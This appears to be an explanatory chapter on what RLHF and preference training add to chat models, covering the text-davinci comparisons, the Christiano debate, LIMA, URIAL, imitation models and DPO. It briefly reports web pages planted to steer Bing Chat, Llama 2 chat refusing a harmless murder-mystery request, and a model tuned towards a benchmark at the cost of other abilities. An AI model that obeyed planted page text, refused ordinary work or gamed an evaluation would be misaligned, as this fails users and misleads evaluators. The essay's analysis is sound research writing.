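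Scale, a company that supplies human labour for training AI models, compared text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. One test asked the models to classify 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews, which is small enough to be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 had done with them. Its accuracy was more than 30% higher than text-davinci-002's without examples, so text-davinci-002 must have scored about 70% or less.

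So the older model could do the task when given examples, while the newer one needed only the instruction. Reinforcement learning, or whatever else OpenAI changed between the two models, mainly made an existing ability easier to use. This matters a lot in conversation, because few people start a chat by giving worked examples.

Scale's workers also compared the models' explanations of their classifications and preferred text-davinci-003's about 75% of the time, even though only text-davinci-002 had an example in its prompt. A 75% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 191 Elo points. The sample was only 100 explanations, so the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points either way.

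The new model, text-davinci-003, was also better at rhyme and metre. When asked for a short rhyming poem about winter in New York, text-davinci-002 rhymed a few lines and then lost the pattern, while text-davinci-003 wrote in couplets. The new model also attempted iambic pentameter when asked, and text-davinci-002 did not.

The human comparison is harder to interpret because text-davinci-003 wrote about 65% more text when given identical prompts. When Scale asked for one-sentence summaries, its summaries averaged 42 words against 23, and the shortest had 32. Scale found that the extra text usually included important information, but it reports no correction for length in the 75% figure. Scale also had an interest in the result, because it provided the human feedback for text-davinci-003. If its evaluators came from the same workforce, or had learned the same standards, they may have favoured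 a model trained to please people like them.

The training methods differed less than the words "supervised" and "reinforcement learning" suggest. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME, which used answers that people had written and model-written answers that raters had given 7 out of 7 for overall quality. FeedME used no preference pairs, so it was not preference training as defined here, but raters had already selected many of the answers.

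Selection of this kind moves a model towards what raters like, much as picking the best of several summaries did in the experiments of Stiennon and colleagues. If raters give the top grade to a share p of a model's answers to a prompt, a model that reproduced only those answers would differ from the original by

KL = log(1/p)

which is 2.3 when one answer in ten gets the top grade. The filter stops there, because it treats every 7 alike. A commenter in a 2023 discussion of the two models noted that a model trained on a bucket of good answers never learns to do better than a typical answer in the bucket. A reward model can keep ranking the answers inside it.

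Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 therefore tests what a reward model adds after raters have already filtered the training answers, and probably understates what human judgement adds in total. Another commenter raised the possibility that some of the answers rated 7 came from models already trained with RLHF. If so, text-davinci-002 gained part of the effect of RLHF by training on those answers.

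Differences in data could also make the reward model's contribution look larger than it was. According to the model index, OpenAI generally used the best datasets available at the time, so models with the same training method might have learned from different data. OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 later, possibly with better example answers, more varied prompts or additional pretraining. Any of these could explain improvements such as better rhymes, even without a reward model.

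Users disagreed about how much the models had improved. One developer, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year, saw a large improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 but a much less clear one from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003. The first step, however, combined a new base model with supervised training. Another user had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 and found its dialogue unimpressive, but thought ChatGPT was qualitatively better on the day it came out. ChatGPT differed from text-davinci-002 in its dialogue data as well as its reward model, so both impressions can be accurate.

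### Christiano and his critic

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on simulated robots and Atari games, left OpenAI at the start of 2021. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (January 2023), he defended his earlier work against some people concerned about AI safety, who held that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so sped up the development of dangerous systems. Christiano replied that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation learning worked nearly as well and cruder methods could fix many obvious problems.

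A critic in the comments, whom Christiano later called Oliver, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. He thought "approximately the only difference from GPT-3 was the presence of RLHF" and credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as an extra $10 billion of investment in capabilities research.

Christiano thought the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 was real but modest. He thought it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with its user, that it had made ChatGPT far easier to access than a developers' service, and that people hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought the effect would have been "very similar" with supervised learning on good dialogues.

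Oliver doubted that OpenAI could have produced such dialogues easily. He argued that RLHF lets developers train for a wider range of goals, and that writing examples would have taken more work and given less control over details, such as keeping the chatbot from saying controversial things. He thought this had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that example answers specify behaviour in more detail than rankings do, and that "supervised fine-tuning is worse" for other reasons. He thought earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

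OpenAI's launch post settles part of the dispute by showing that RLHF was not the only difference from GPT-3, since ChatGPT also had a newer base model and new dialogue data. Christiano was also right to bet that OpenAI had written supervised examples for ChatGPT. The two men's disagreement about earlier chatbots is harder to resolve, but LaMDA gives each some support because it improved with both model size and human labels.

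These facts don't settle the central disagreement, partly because the two men were mostly discussing ChatGPT's impact. Christiano could believe that supervised training produces worse replies and still expect almost the same public reaction, so InstructGPT's win over its supervised counterpart doesn't refute him. Raters saw those two models' answers side by side, but people who opened ChatGPT in December 2022 had no supervised version to compare it with. They compared it with the weaker chatbots they remembered, if they remembered any.

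OpenAI staff described the release in similar terms. Jan Leike, who had taken over Christiano's former team, said that ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than its predecessors, and that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. He said that ChatGPT did more of what people wanted, talked in dialogue and was easy to access. John Schulman, who according to Patel led the creation of ChatGPT, said that it inferred users' intentions more readily and that they could get what they wanted by going back and forth. Rankings can teach a model to infer intent better, but going back and forth depends at least as much on dialogue data and a chat window.

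Similar models drew far less public attention for months, which is good evidence that access mattered to ChatGPT's popularity. It is little evidence about the quality of ChatGPT's replies, because a free website can bring a hundred million people to a model without improving its answers. A reward model can also make answers better without attracting more users.

Even the disagreement over money narrowed once Oliver and Christiano defined their terms. Oliver put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make his $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. This agreement was about ChatGPT as a product, however, and Oliver still attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF.

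In a footnote he added much later, Christiano wrote that he still thought RLHF was great, but that people overestimated its practical effect compared with the training methods developers would otherwise have used. This is narrower than claiming that RLHF has little effect. GPT-3 without further training is a poor baseline for testing his claim, because no company would have released that model as a chatbot in 2022.

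### Bing Chat

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, which looked like a test of the dispute. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, soon became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF. Oliver returned to the discussion of Christiano's post and argued that, if Gwern was right, Bing Chat showed the result of training a chatbot on transcripts with the next best method, and that this result was "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

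Oliver acknowledged that the argument depends on Gwern's guess. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, a stronger model than the one underlying ChatGPT. The confirmation did not establish what later training Microsoft had used, but it adds support to the conclusion that a stronger base model doesn't guarantee a better conversation.

One commenter accepted Gwern's story but thought the problem was Microsoft's poor supervised training, not the lack of RLHF. He pointed out that Bing Chat repeated itself heavily while text-davinci-002 and LaMDA did not, though neither had gone through RLHF. On this view, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem with better example answers. Oliver was sceptical and offered a bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Bing Chat with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would remain substantially worse than ChatGPT's.

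Unlike ChatGPT at that time, Bing Chat also searched the web. Users tried to steer its behaviour by writing web pages for it to find, a kind of attack ChatGPT didn't face. A fair test would have given both chatbots the same search tool and the same hostile users.

The Bing episode exposed a weakness in using text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to judge RLHF. Scale had given both models ordinary tasks, and average performance on reviews and summaries is a poor guide to what a chatbot will do when thousands of people try to provoke it. One participant guessed that RLHF improved good replies modestly and did more to prevent bad ones. That would explain why Christiano saw only small improvements in side-by-side tests while Oliver saw the difference between a sellable product and an unsellable one. The guess fits what OpenAI claimed for RLHF in the launch post.

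How much the bad replies matter depends on the user. A company that shows every reply to the public can't ignore them, but someone who generates five drafts and keeps the best can ignore the other four, as another commenter observed about his own use of ChatGPT.

### What GPT-4 adds to the evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) directly compares a base model with its RLHF version, though on exams rather than conversation. Across the multiple-choice sections of a set of academic and professional tests, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

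The exam results are strong evidence that RLHF added almost no knowledge of the kind exams test, but weak evidence about conversation, because a multiple-choice exam tests almost none of what raters reward in a reply. The model doesn't have to work out what the person wants, decide how much to explain or choose a tone, and it has no chance to ramble.

The report also compares replies to 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or OpenAI's API. Human raters, asked which model's reply the user would have wanted, preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of the prompts, a lead of about 149 Elo points. Both models had gone through RLHF, so its presence alone can't explain the gap. A better base model is the most natural explanation and supports Christiano's view that the strength of the underlying model matters a great deal. But OpenAI also improved its post-training between the two models,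 and the 70.2% includes any effect of those improvements.

Comparing this lead with InstructGPT's lead over its supervised counterpart wouldn't show whether a better base model or a reward model helps more, because the two tests used different prompts, raters and comparison models.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but it improved greatly after RLHF. InstructGPT had shown a similar pattern on the same test.

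## Good chat models trained without a reward model, 2023 to 2026

In January 2023, Christiano guessed that ChatGPT would have had nearly the same impact with supervised training on good dialogues instead of RLHF. Four months later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Meta published *LIMA*, which describes a chat model trained without preference pairs or a reward model. They fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA 65B on exactly 1,000 prompts and example answers.

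### A thousand examples

Most of the answers came from the web: 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote another 200 and took the last 50 from a collection of language tasks. They wanted varied prompts but a single style of answer, that of a helpful assistant, so they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short, used the first person or referred to other answers. When they wrote answers themselves, they often acknowledged the question first.

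LIMA's training answers averaged about 685 tokens, while many of those in InstructGPT's supervised stage were no longer than a sentence. LIMA had far fewer examples, but most showed a fully developed reply, so it was a better test of what example answers can do than the supervised model that lost to InstructGPT.

Crowdworkers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of five other systems, and they could say that neither answer was significantly better. The paper's headline figures count these ties in LIMA's favour. The forum post *MetaAI*, a critique of the paper, gives the wins and losses separately:

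| Opponent | LIMA better | Neither | Opponent better | LIMA equal or better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 74% |
| text-davinci-003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 65% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 58% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 43% |

Alpaca 65B used the same base model as LIMA and was trained on 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model wrote. Bard was Google's chatbot and Claude was Anthropic's. The result against text-davinci-003 is the most striking because OpenAI had trained that model with RLHF.

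Zhou and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the model's answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples didn't raise it.

None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples was a conversation. In ten live chats with the researchers, the model referred back to earlier turns surprisingly well, but in six of the chats it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comment threads, and retrained the model from the start. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

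Thirty dialogues can't have taught a network much about how people talk. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the model already had the ability, and they took their results as strong support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", where "alignment" means training a base model to act as an assistant. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. They reasoned that if this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

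### What LIMA's win rates leave open

Counting ties for one side makes that side look better. By the same method, GPT-4 equalled or beat LIMA 82% of the time, and text-davinci-003 did so 56% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, LIMA leads text-davinci-003 by about 31 Elo points and trails GPT-4 by about 143. LIMA's lead over text-davinci-003 may also be due to chance. With one judgement per prompt, LIMA had about 132 wins and 105 losses, and two equally good models would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten.

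Even a clear win over text-davinci-003 wouldn't have shown how much RLHF adds, because that model was built on a different base model, GPT-3.5. LIMA's defeats are hard to interpret for the same reason. Claude, which Anthropic had trained with reinforcement learning on an AI model's judgements, beat LIMA more than twice as often as it lost. It was close to LIMA in size, with 52 billion parameters by the researchers' account, but it also had a different base model.

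Of the models compared with LIMA, only Alpaca had the same base model. LIMA won against Alpaca about twice as often as it lost, with 1/52 as many training examples, so the choice of examples clearly matters a great deal. Because neither was trained with a reward model, the comparison can't show what one would have added.

People's preferences also influenced LIMA in other ways. Stack Exchange users vote answers up or down, and the researchers took the top answer to a question only if it had a score of at least 10. They chose the Reddit stories from the most upvoted posts. They also picked the final version of the model by hand, using 50 further prompts, because the usual automatic measure was misleading. LIMA got worse at predicting held-out answers as its replies improved. Raters' judgements had influenced text-davinci-002 in much the same way.

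The critique's author also objected that developers use RLHF mainly to make harmful, abusive or false replies rarer. A chatbot that abuses its users a tenth of the time is worse than one that doesn't, even if its answers are otherwise slightly better. Zhou and colleagues had included 13 full or partial refusals in LIMA's training data, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. But when a user proposed secretly sedating a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The researchers didn't test the other systems on the 30 prompts. They acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can often produce a weak answer. This fits the guess, from the argument over Bing Chat, that RLHF does more to prevent bad replies than to improve good ones.

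The evidence about conversation itself is thin. All 300 comparisons were of single answers, and the researchers graded the ten chats themselves.

### A prompt in place of training

If later training only selects a format, a good prompt might do the same job. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) examined what training changes, token by token, and then tested this idea.

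They gave a chat model a question and recorded its answer, always taking the most probable token. For each token in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer up to that point, and checked where the base model ranked that token. A position is "unshifted" if the token ranked first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

Across 1,000 prompts, the token produced by Llama 2 7B's chat version was also the base model's most likely token at 77.7% of positions, and among its three most likely at 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% of tokens counted as shifted. They mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Remember" and "cannot". Words that carried knowledge, such as the name of a dog breed and its weight, were mostly unshifted. The two models differed most at the start of an answer and less as it went on.

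These figures make the two models look more alike than a user would find them, because at every position the base model was given the chat model's own words up to that point. If the 22.3% of positions where its first choice differed were spread at random, a base model writing on its own would diverge from the chat model's answer at the fourth or fifth token on average, and would match the first 20 tokens less than 1% of the time. The shifts cluster near the beginning, so in practice it would diverge even sooner. A reply that opens with "I cannot" continues very differently from one that opens with "Here are", even though the openings differ by only a token or two.

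This method also does not separate the effect of preference training from that of supervised training on example answers. Lin and colleagues examined two 7-billion-parameter chat models that had only supervised training. The share of shifted positions was between 5% and 8% for both of them and for the model trained with RLHF.

The prompt they designed, called URIAL, has general instructions and three questions with model answers, 1,011 tokens in all. One question is about renewable energy, one asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and one asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answers greet the user, set out numbered points where appropriate and close with a friendly summary. GPT-4 graded the resulting replies for helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT graded them for safety. The table shows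 average scores out of 5:

| Base model | Base model with only the question in a template | Base model with URIAL | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | not listed | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The style of the examples accounted for much of the gain. Plainly written examples raised Llama 2 7B's engagement score from 3.09 to 3.23, while URIAL raised it to 4.65. Human annotators compared how Llama 2 70B with URIAL and its RLHF version replied to 100 prompts. They found no difference in about three-quarters of cases, preferred URIAL in 16.5%, and preferred the RLHF version in 8.4%.

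This is harder to dismiss than LIMA's result, because both methods started from the same base model. A thousand-token prompt made Llama 2 70B answer about as well as Meta's entire later training did, at least on single questions of this kind. However, Meta's training had faults. Its chat model refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery because it said such stories might cause harm, while the same base model with URIAL gave ten. Matching one cautious chat model doesn't show that a prompt could match the best preference training. Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for further training, and they expect mathematics, coding and similar tasks to need it.

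The prompt also drew on human preferences. Lin and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often used lists, which they attribute to a reward model trained on human feedback, and they rewrote their examples in those models' style. They adapted the general instructions from those Meta supplied for Llama 2's chat version. Their one- or two-page prompt therefore described a style that raters had already helped to choose.

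### Models that copied ChatGPT

In 2023 many developers copied that style on a larger scale by fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models this way to find out what they learned. They started from base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and used up to 150 million tokens of training data, mostly conversations that ChatGPT's users had posted online.

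The results at first surprised the researchers. In a blind comparison on 255 prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Like LIMA's figure, this one counts ties in the imitation's favour. The researchers excluded coding questions because crowdworkers couldn't reliably judge them.

Tests with known answers gave a different picture. Natural Questions is a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, with answers in Wikipedia:

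| Training data | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation made the models less accurate than their base models, while training narrowly on similar questions closed about a third of the gap with ChatGPT for the smaller model and nearly two-thirds for the larger. Broad imitation also brought no improvement on tests of general knowledge and programming. Adding more imitation data hardly changed the crowdworkers' ratings, but using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores.

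The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the imitation model also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the base model and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. GPT-4 judged that 98% of the imitation model's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 57% of the base model's. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. A crowdworker who didn't know the subject would have had little reason to give it a low rating.

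Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models. Their results support this for factual accuracy. But the same experiment shows that one model can cheaply learn another's conversational manner. They note that a group with an equally good base model could easily mimic a rival's persona without paying for its own fine-tuning data.

This cheapness creates a problem for anyone who cites imitation models as evidence that preference training is unnecessary. When the example answers come from a teacher model, the average SFT loss has two parts:

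average loss = H(teacher) + KL(teacher, student)

H is the unpredictability of the teacher's answers, which the student can't change, so training can only reduce the KL divergence. The divergence reaches zero when the student gives every answer the same probability as the teacher does. If RLHF has multiplied the probability of each of the teacher's answers by e^(r/β), a perfect student ends up with the same reweighting, even though it was never trained on a reward score or a preference pair. Real students don't match the teacher exactly, but training moves them closer to it. For example, the imitation models became less toxic with more data because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did.

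This problem affects LIMA much less because people wrote its examples. LIMA is therefore better evidence than the imitations, even though its researchers were aiming for the style of an AI assistant.

### Objections to the superficial alignment hypothesis

The hypothesis combines a claim about where ability comes from with a claim about how few examples it takes to bring it out. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the second by fine-tuning base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, multi-step questions or following instructions. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

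P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant for each model and task. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies the score by the same factor, so a thousand examples are no natural stopping point. (The law must eventually fail, because no score can exceed 100%.)

The researchers then sorted Llama 3 8B's wrong answers by type. Training had taught the model to break a problem into smaller questions before giving the answer. Errors in following this format had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. They concluded that the hypothesis describes style well but ability poorly.

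They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems, then tested both on new school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, judging pairs of answers with the prompt from the LIMA paper, preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. GPT-4o did favour the more accurate model on multi-step factual questions, so style doesn't always outweigh accuracy. But because this preference test can so strongly favour the less accurate model, it can't establish that a thousand examples have brought out everything a model knows.

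*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) attributes a similar objection to Lambert's 2025 textbook. If a model already had the knowledge and ability for a task, a little training should bring it to its best performance, but many tasks need a great deal of training. This objection is compatible with Lambert's view that the base model limits how well a model can perform after training, because a model can start far below that limit.

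Both objections depend on what it means to "have" an ability. A model that solves 15% of problems after one kind of training and 47% after another may have learned something new, or it may have learned to use an ability it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for either explanation. Their experiments don't show which is right, and the original hypothesis was too vague to settle the question.

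### Measuring the shortest program

Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced the vague terms with a quantity. Suppose that someone has a base model's weights, θ, and wants a score of at least δ on a task T. They write a program that uses the weights to do the task. The task's complexity, given the model, is the length of the shortest program that succeeds:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

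A program here includes everything someone must add to the model, such as code, prompts, training examples or extra weights. Standard software libraries don't count toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available. The definition includes the target score δ, so it allows for the objection that the last few points may require far more added length than the first.

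Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so the researchers looked for short ones in three ways. They put worked examples in a prompt (as URIAL does), fine-tuned the model on a small set of examples, or added a small number of trained weights. They compressed any text with the model, so a passage to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, and predictable text adds little to the program's length. The length of each program they found is an upper limit on a task's complexity, since a shorter program may exist.

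Instruction following was measured with IFEval, in which a model writes an ordinary piece of text under rules that software can check, such as using only lower-case letters or no commas. The three open base models tested, with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, all reached their best scores with programs of somewhat more than 10 million bits, or roughly one to three megabytes. The pretraining data was tens of terabytes.

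The researchers also compared two of the models before and after post-training (all training after pretraining). The best score they could get from Olmo 3 7B, the Allen Institute's open model, was 26.6% with random weights and 68.5% after pretraining, but reaching 68.5% took a program of about 25 million bits. After post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, made little difference. By this measure, pretraining made strong performance possible, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach it by a factor of about 2,500. Post-training could also raise the score itself, from 49.6% to 70.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3.

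That saving arises because whatever Olmo 3 learned from its post-training data, about 45 billion tokens or 180 gigabytes, now counts as part of its weights instead of the program. The data also included training data for IFEval, which the researchers acknowledge could partly explain the result. Post-training combined several methods, so the comparison does not isolate the contribution of preference data.

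IFEval is also a poor measure of conversational quality, because a rude or useless reply can obey all its rules. A network with random weights could reach 26.6%, presumably because some rules are easy to obey without writing anything sensible. For their short programs, the researchers trained on answers written by a finished Olmo 3 model, keeping only those that passed the rule checks. The imitation problem therefore applies here too, though less seriously, because software rather than raters decided which answers were good.

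### Small changes with large effects

A megabyte is small next to terabytes of pretraining data, but the length of a change doesn't measure how much difference it makes to the user. A one-line instruction to refuse every request is a few dozen bytes long and would ruin any chat model. In the earlier example of the panicking user, preference training raised the chance of a warm reply from 10% to 86%. That turns a usually curt assistant into a usually kind one, with a KL divergence of about 1.6 nats, or 2.3 bits.

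Human preference data also carries little information. Raghavendra, in *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, describes the signal in each example as weaker in preference training. A label that picks one of two answers carries at most one bit, so the 64,832 labels in the summary experiments of Stiennon and colleagues carry at most 8 kilobytes, and less in practice because raters disagree. Yet those labels helped a model beat a supervised model ten times its size. Evidence that later training adds little information therefore doesn't show that raters contributed little to conversational quality.

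A short program may also be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. Anyone can copy URIAL's 1,011 tokens, but Lin and colleagues wrote them after studying chat models that had already gone through rounds of human comparison. Preference training may be a good way to discover which small change people want, even if a prompt or a few examples can reproduce that change afterwards.

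A few kilobytes of preference labels can't hold the facts, languages and turns of phrase that a chat model uses, so these must come from elsewhere, mainly pretraining. LIMA and URIAL show that a few example answers can bring a base model much closer to giving replies that people like, at least for single answers to ordinary questions. These results don't show how much a reward model or preference pairs would add after that.

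## What preference training adds to the same base model, 2023 to 2026

LIMA and URIAL showed how well a base model can converse when given example answers, but neither had a counterpart with preference training added. The direct experiment is to take a model that has already learned from example answers, train it further on preferences, and have a judge compare the two versions. OpenAI had done this with InstructGPT, which beat its supervised counterpart 73.4% of the time. From 2023, open base models such as Meta's LLaMA let outside researchers run the same experiment, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) greatly reduced the computation required.

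### How DPO does without a reward model

Most RLHF projects used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the frozen copy of its starting point, the reward model, and a network that predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. DPO needs only the first two. Its derivation begins with the formula for the best policy, this time written out in full:

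best policy(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers to x add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because there are too many possible answers. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [best policy(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. The last step puts this difference into the reward model's loss and replaces the best policy with π, the policy in training:

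loss = − log sigmoid(β log [π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)])

The policy now acts as its own reward model. An answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its probability when training began.

Suppose the SFT model gives the warm reply to the panicking user a log probability of −60 and the curt reply −30. Longer replies usually have lower probabilities because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Before training, the policy and its frozen copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. The predicted chance that a rater chooses the warm reply is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the warm reply's log probability to −58 and lowers the curt reply's to −32. The difference between the two changes is 4, so with β at 0.25 the implied reward gap is 1. The prediction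 is now 73% and the loss is 0.31, the same as when a separate reward model scored the replies 2.4 and 1.4.

DPO updates the model less on a pair of answers as the model gets better at predicting which one the rater chose. The size of the update is proportional to 1 minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice. This factor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.27 when the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards is 1, and to 0.05 when the gap is 3. SFT lacks this safeguard, and its loss keeps falling until the model reproduces the example answer with certainty.

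The loss also has the weakness that it depends only on the gap. If training moved the warm reply from −60 down to −61 and the curt one from −30 down to −35, the gap would still be 4 and the loss still 0.31. The warm reply would have become less likely, and the lost probability would have gone to other replies that no rater had seen. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO and RLHF would reach the same policy with perfect optimisation. In practice, basic DPO trains only on the answers in a fixed dataset, while RLHF uses a reward model that can score new answers from the policy.

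### Scores before and after

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) set out partly to answer doubts about how much reinforcement learning had mattered for text-davinci-003. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 example answers, then sampled pairs of answers from that model for another 10,000 instructions. They used AI judges, designed to imitate a varied pool of human raters, to choose between the answers. Across 805 test instructions, reinforcement learning with PPO raised the model's win rate against text-davinci-003 from 44% to 55%, a gain that chance would rarely produce. When the researchers also trained and tested models on human choices, the methods ranked in nearly the same order.

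*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar comparison judged by human raters. The researchers, mostly at Fudan University, fine-tuned LLaMA on example answers (SFT) and then trained it with a stabilised version of PPO (RLHF). On English prompts testing helpfulness, raters preferred the RLHF model 44% of the time and the SFT model 30%. On prompts testing harmlessness, the figures were 62% and 5%.

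Two later projects used DPO on Llama 3 8B. Dong and colleagues compared their SFT model with a DPO version and an iterative version, which went through several rounds of DPO on its own answers. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs, and one of them also on Argilla-7k, a smaller dataset. Both projects report win rates, statistically corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

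| Study | Base model | Source of preferences | Judge | Before | After | Gain in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | AI choices | AI judges | 44% | 55% | 77 |
| Zheng and colleagues, helpfulness | LLaMA | Human choices | People | 30% | 44% | 49 |
| Zheng and colleagues, harmlessness | LLaMA | Human choices | People | 5% | 62% | 225 |
| Dong and colleagues, DPO | Llama 3 8B | Existing pairs | AI judge | 10.2% | 22.5% | 163 |
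| Dong and colleagues, iterative DPO | Llama 3 8B | Reward model trained on public datasets | AI judge | 10.2% | 31.3% | 241 |
| Pang and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | AI ratings | GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 9.4% | 170 |
| Pang and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B | AI ratings | GPT-4.1 | 2.4% | 5.1% | 138 |
| Pang and colleagues, UltraFeedback | Qwen 2.5 7B | AI ratings | GPT-4.1 | 0.2% | 2.4% | Too few wins |
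| Pang and colleagues, Argilla-7k | Llama 3 8B | AI ratings | GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 2.9% | −45 |

Zheng's figures come from comparing the two versions directly, so the "before" and "after" columns give each version's share of wins. The Elo conversion counts the remaining comparisons as ties. The other rows compare each version with a common opponent.

Preference training raised the score in every row but the last. The raw percentages are a misleading measure of these gains. Llama 3 8B gained 12 percentage points from ordinary DPO in Dong's project and fewer than 6 in Pang's, but the two gains are almost equal in Elo points. Pang's gain looks smaller because a stricter judge or a weaker starting model put the scores near the bottom of the scale, where the same Elo gain adds fewer percentage points. The studies used different prompts, opponents and judges, so the Elo column can't support finer comparisons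 than this.

The judge's settings also affect scores. Dong and colleagues' best model scored 31.3% with AlpacaEval's usual configuration and 37.2% with another, a difference of more than a quarter of its gain over the SFT model. A version trained further towards the benchmark scored 44.8%, but its results on academic tests had fallen sharply. The researchers chose which model to present by having people look at its answers to randomly chosen prompts.

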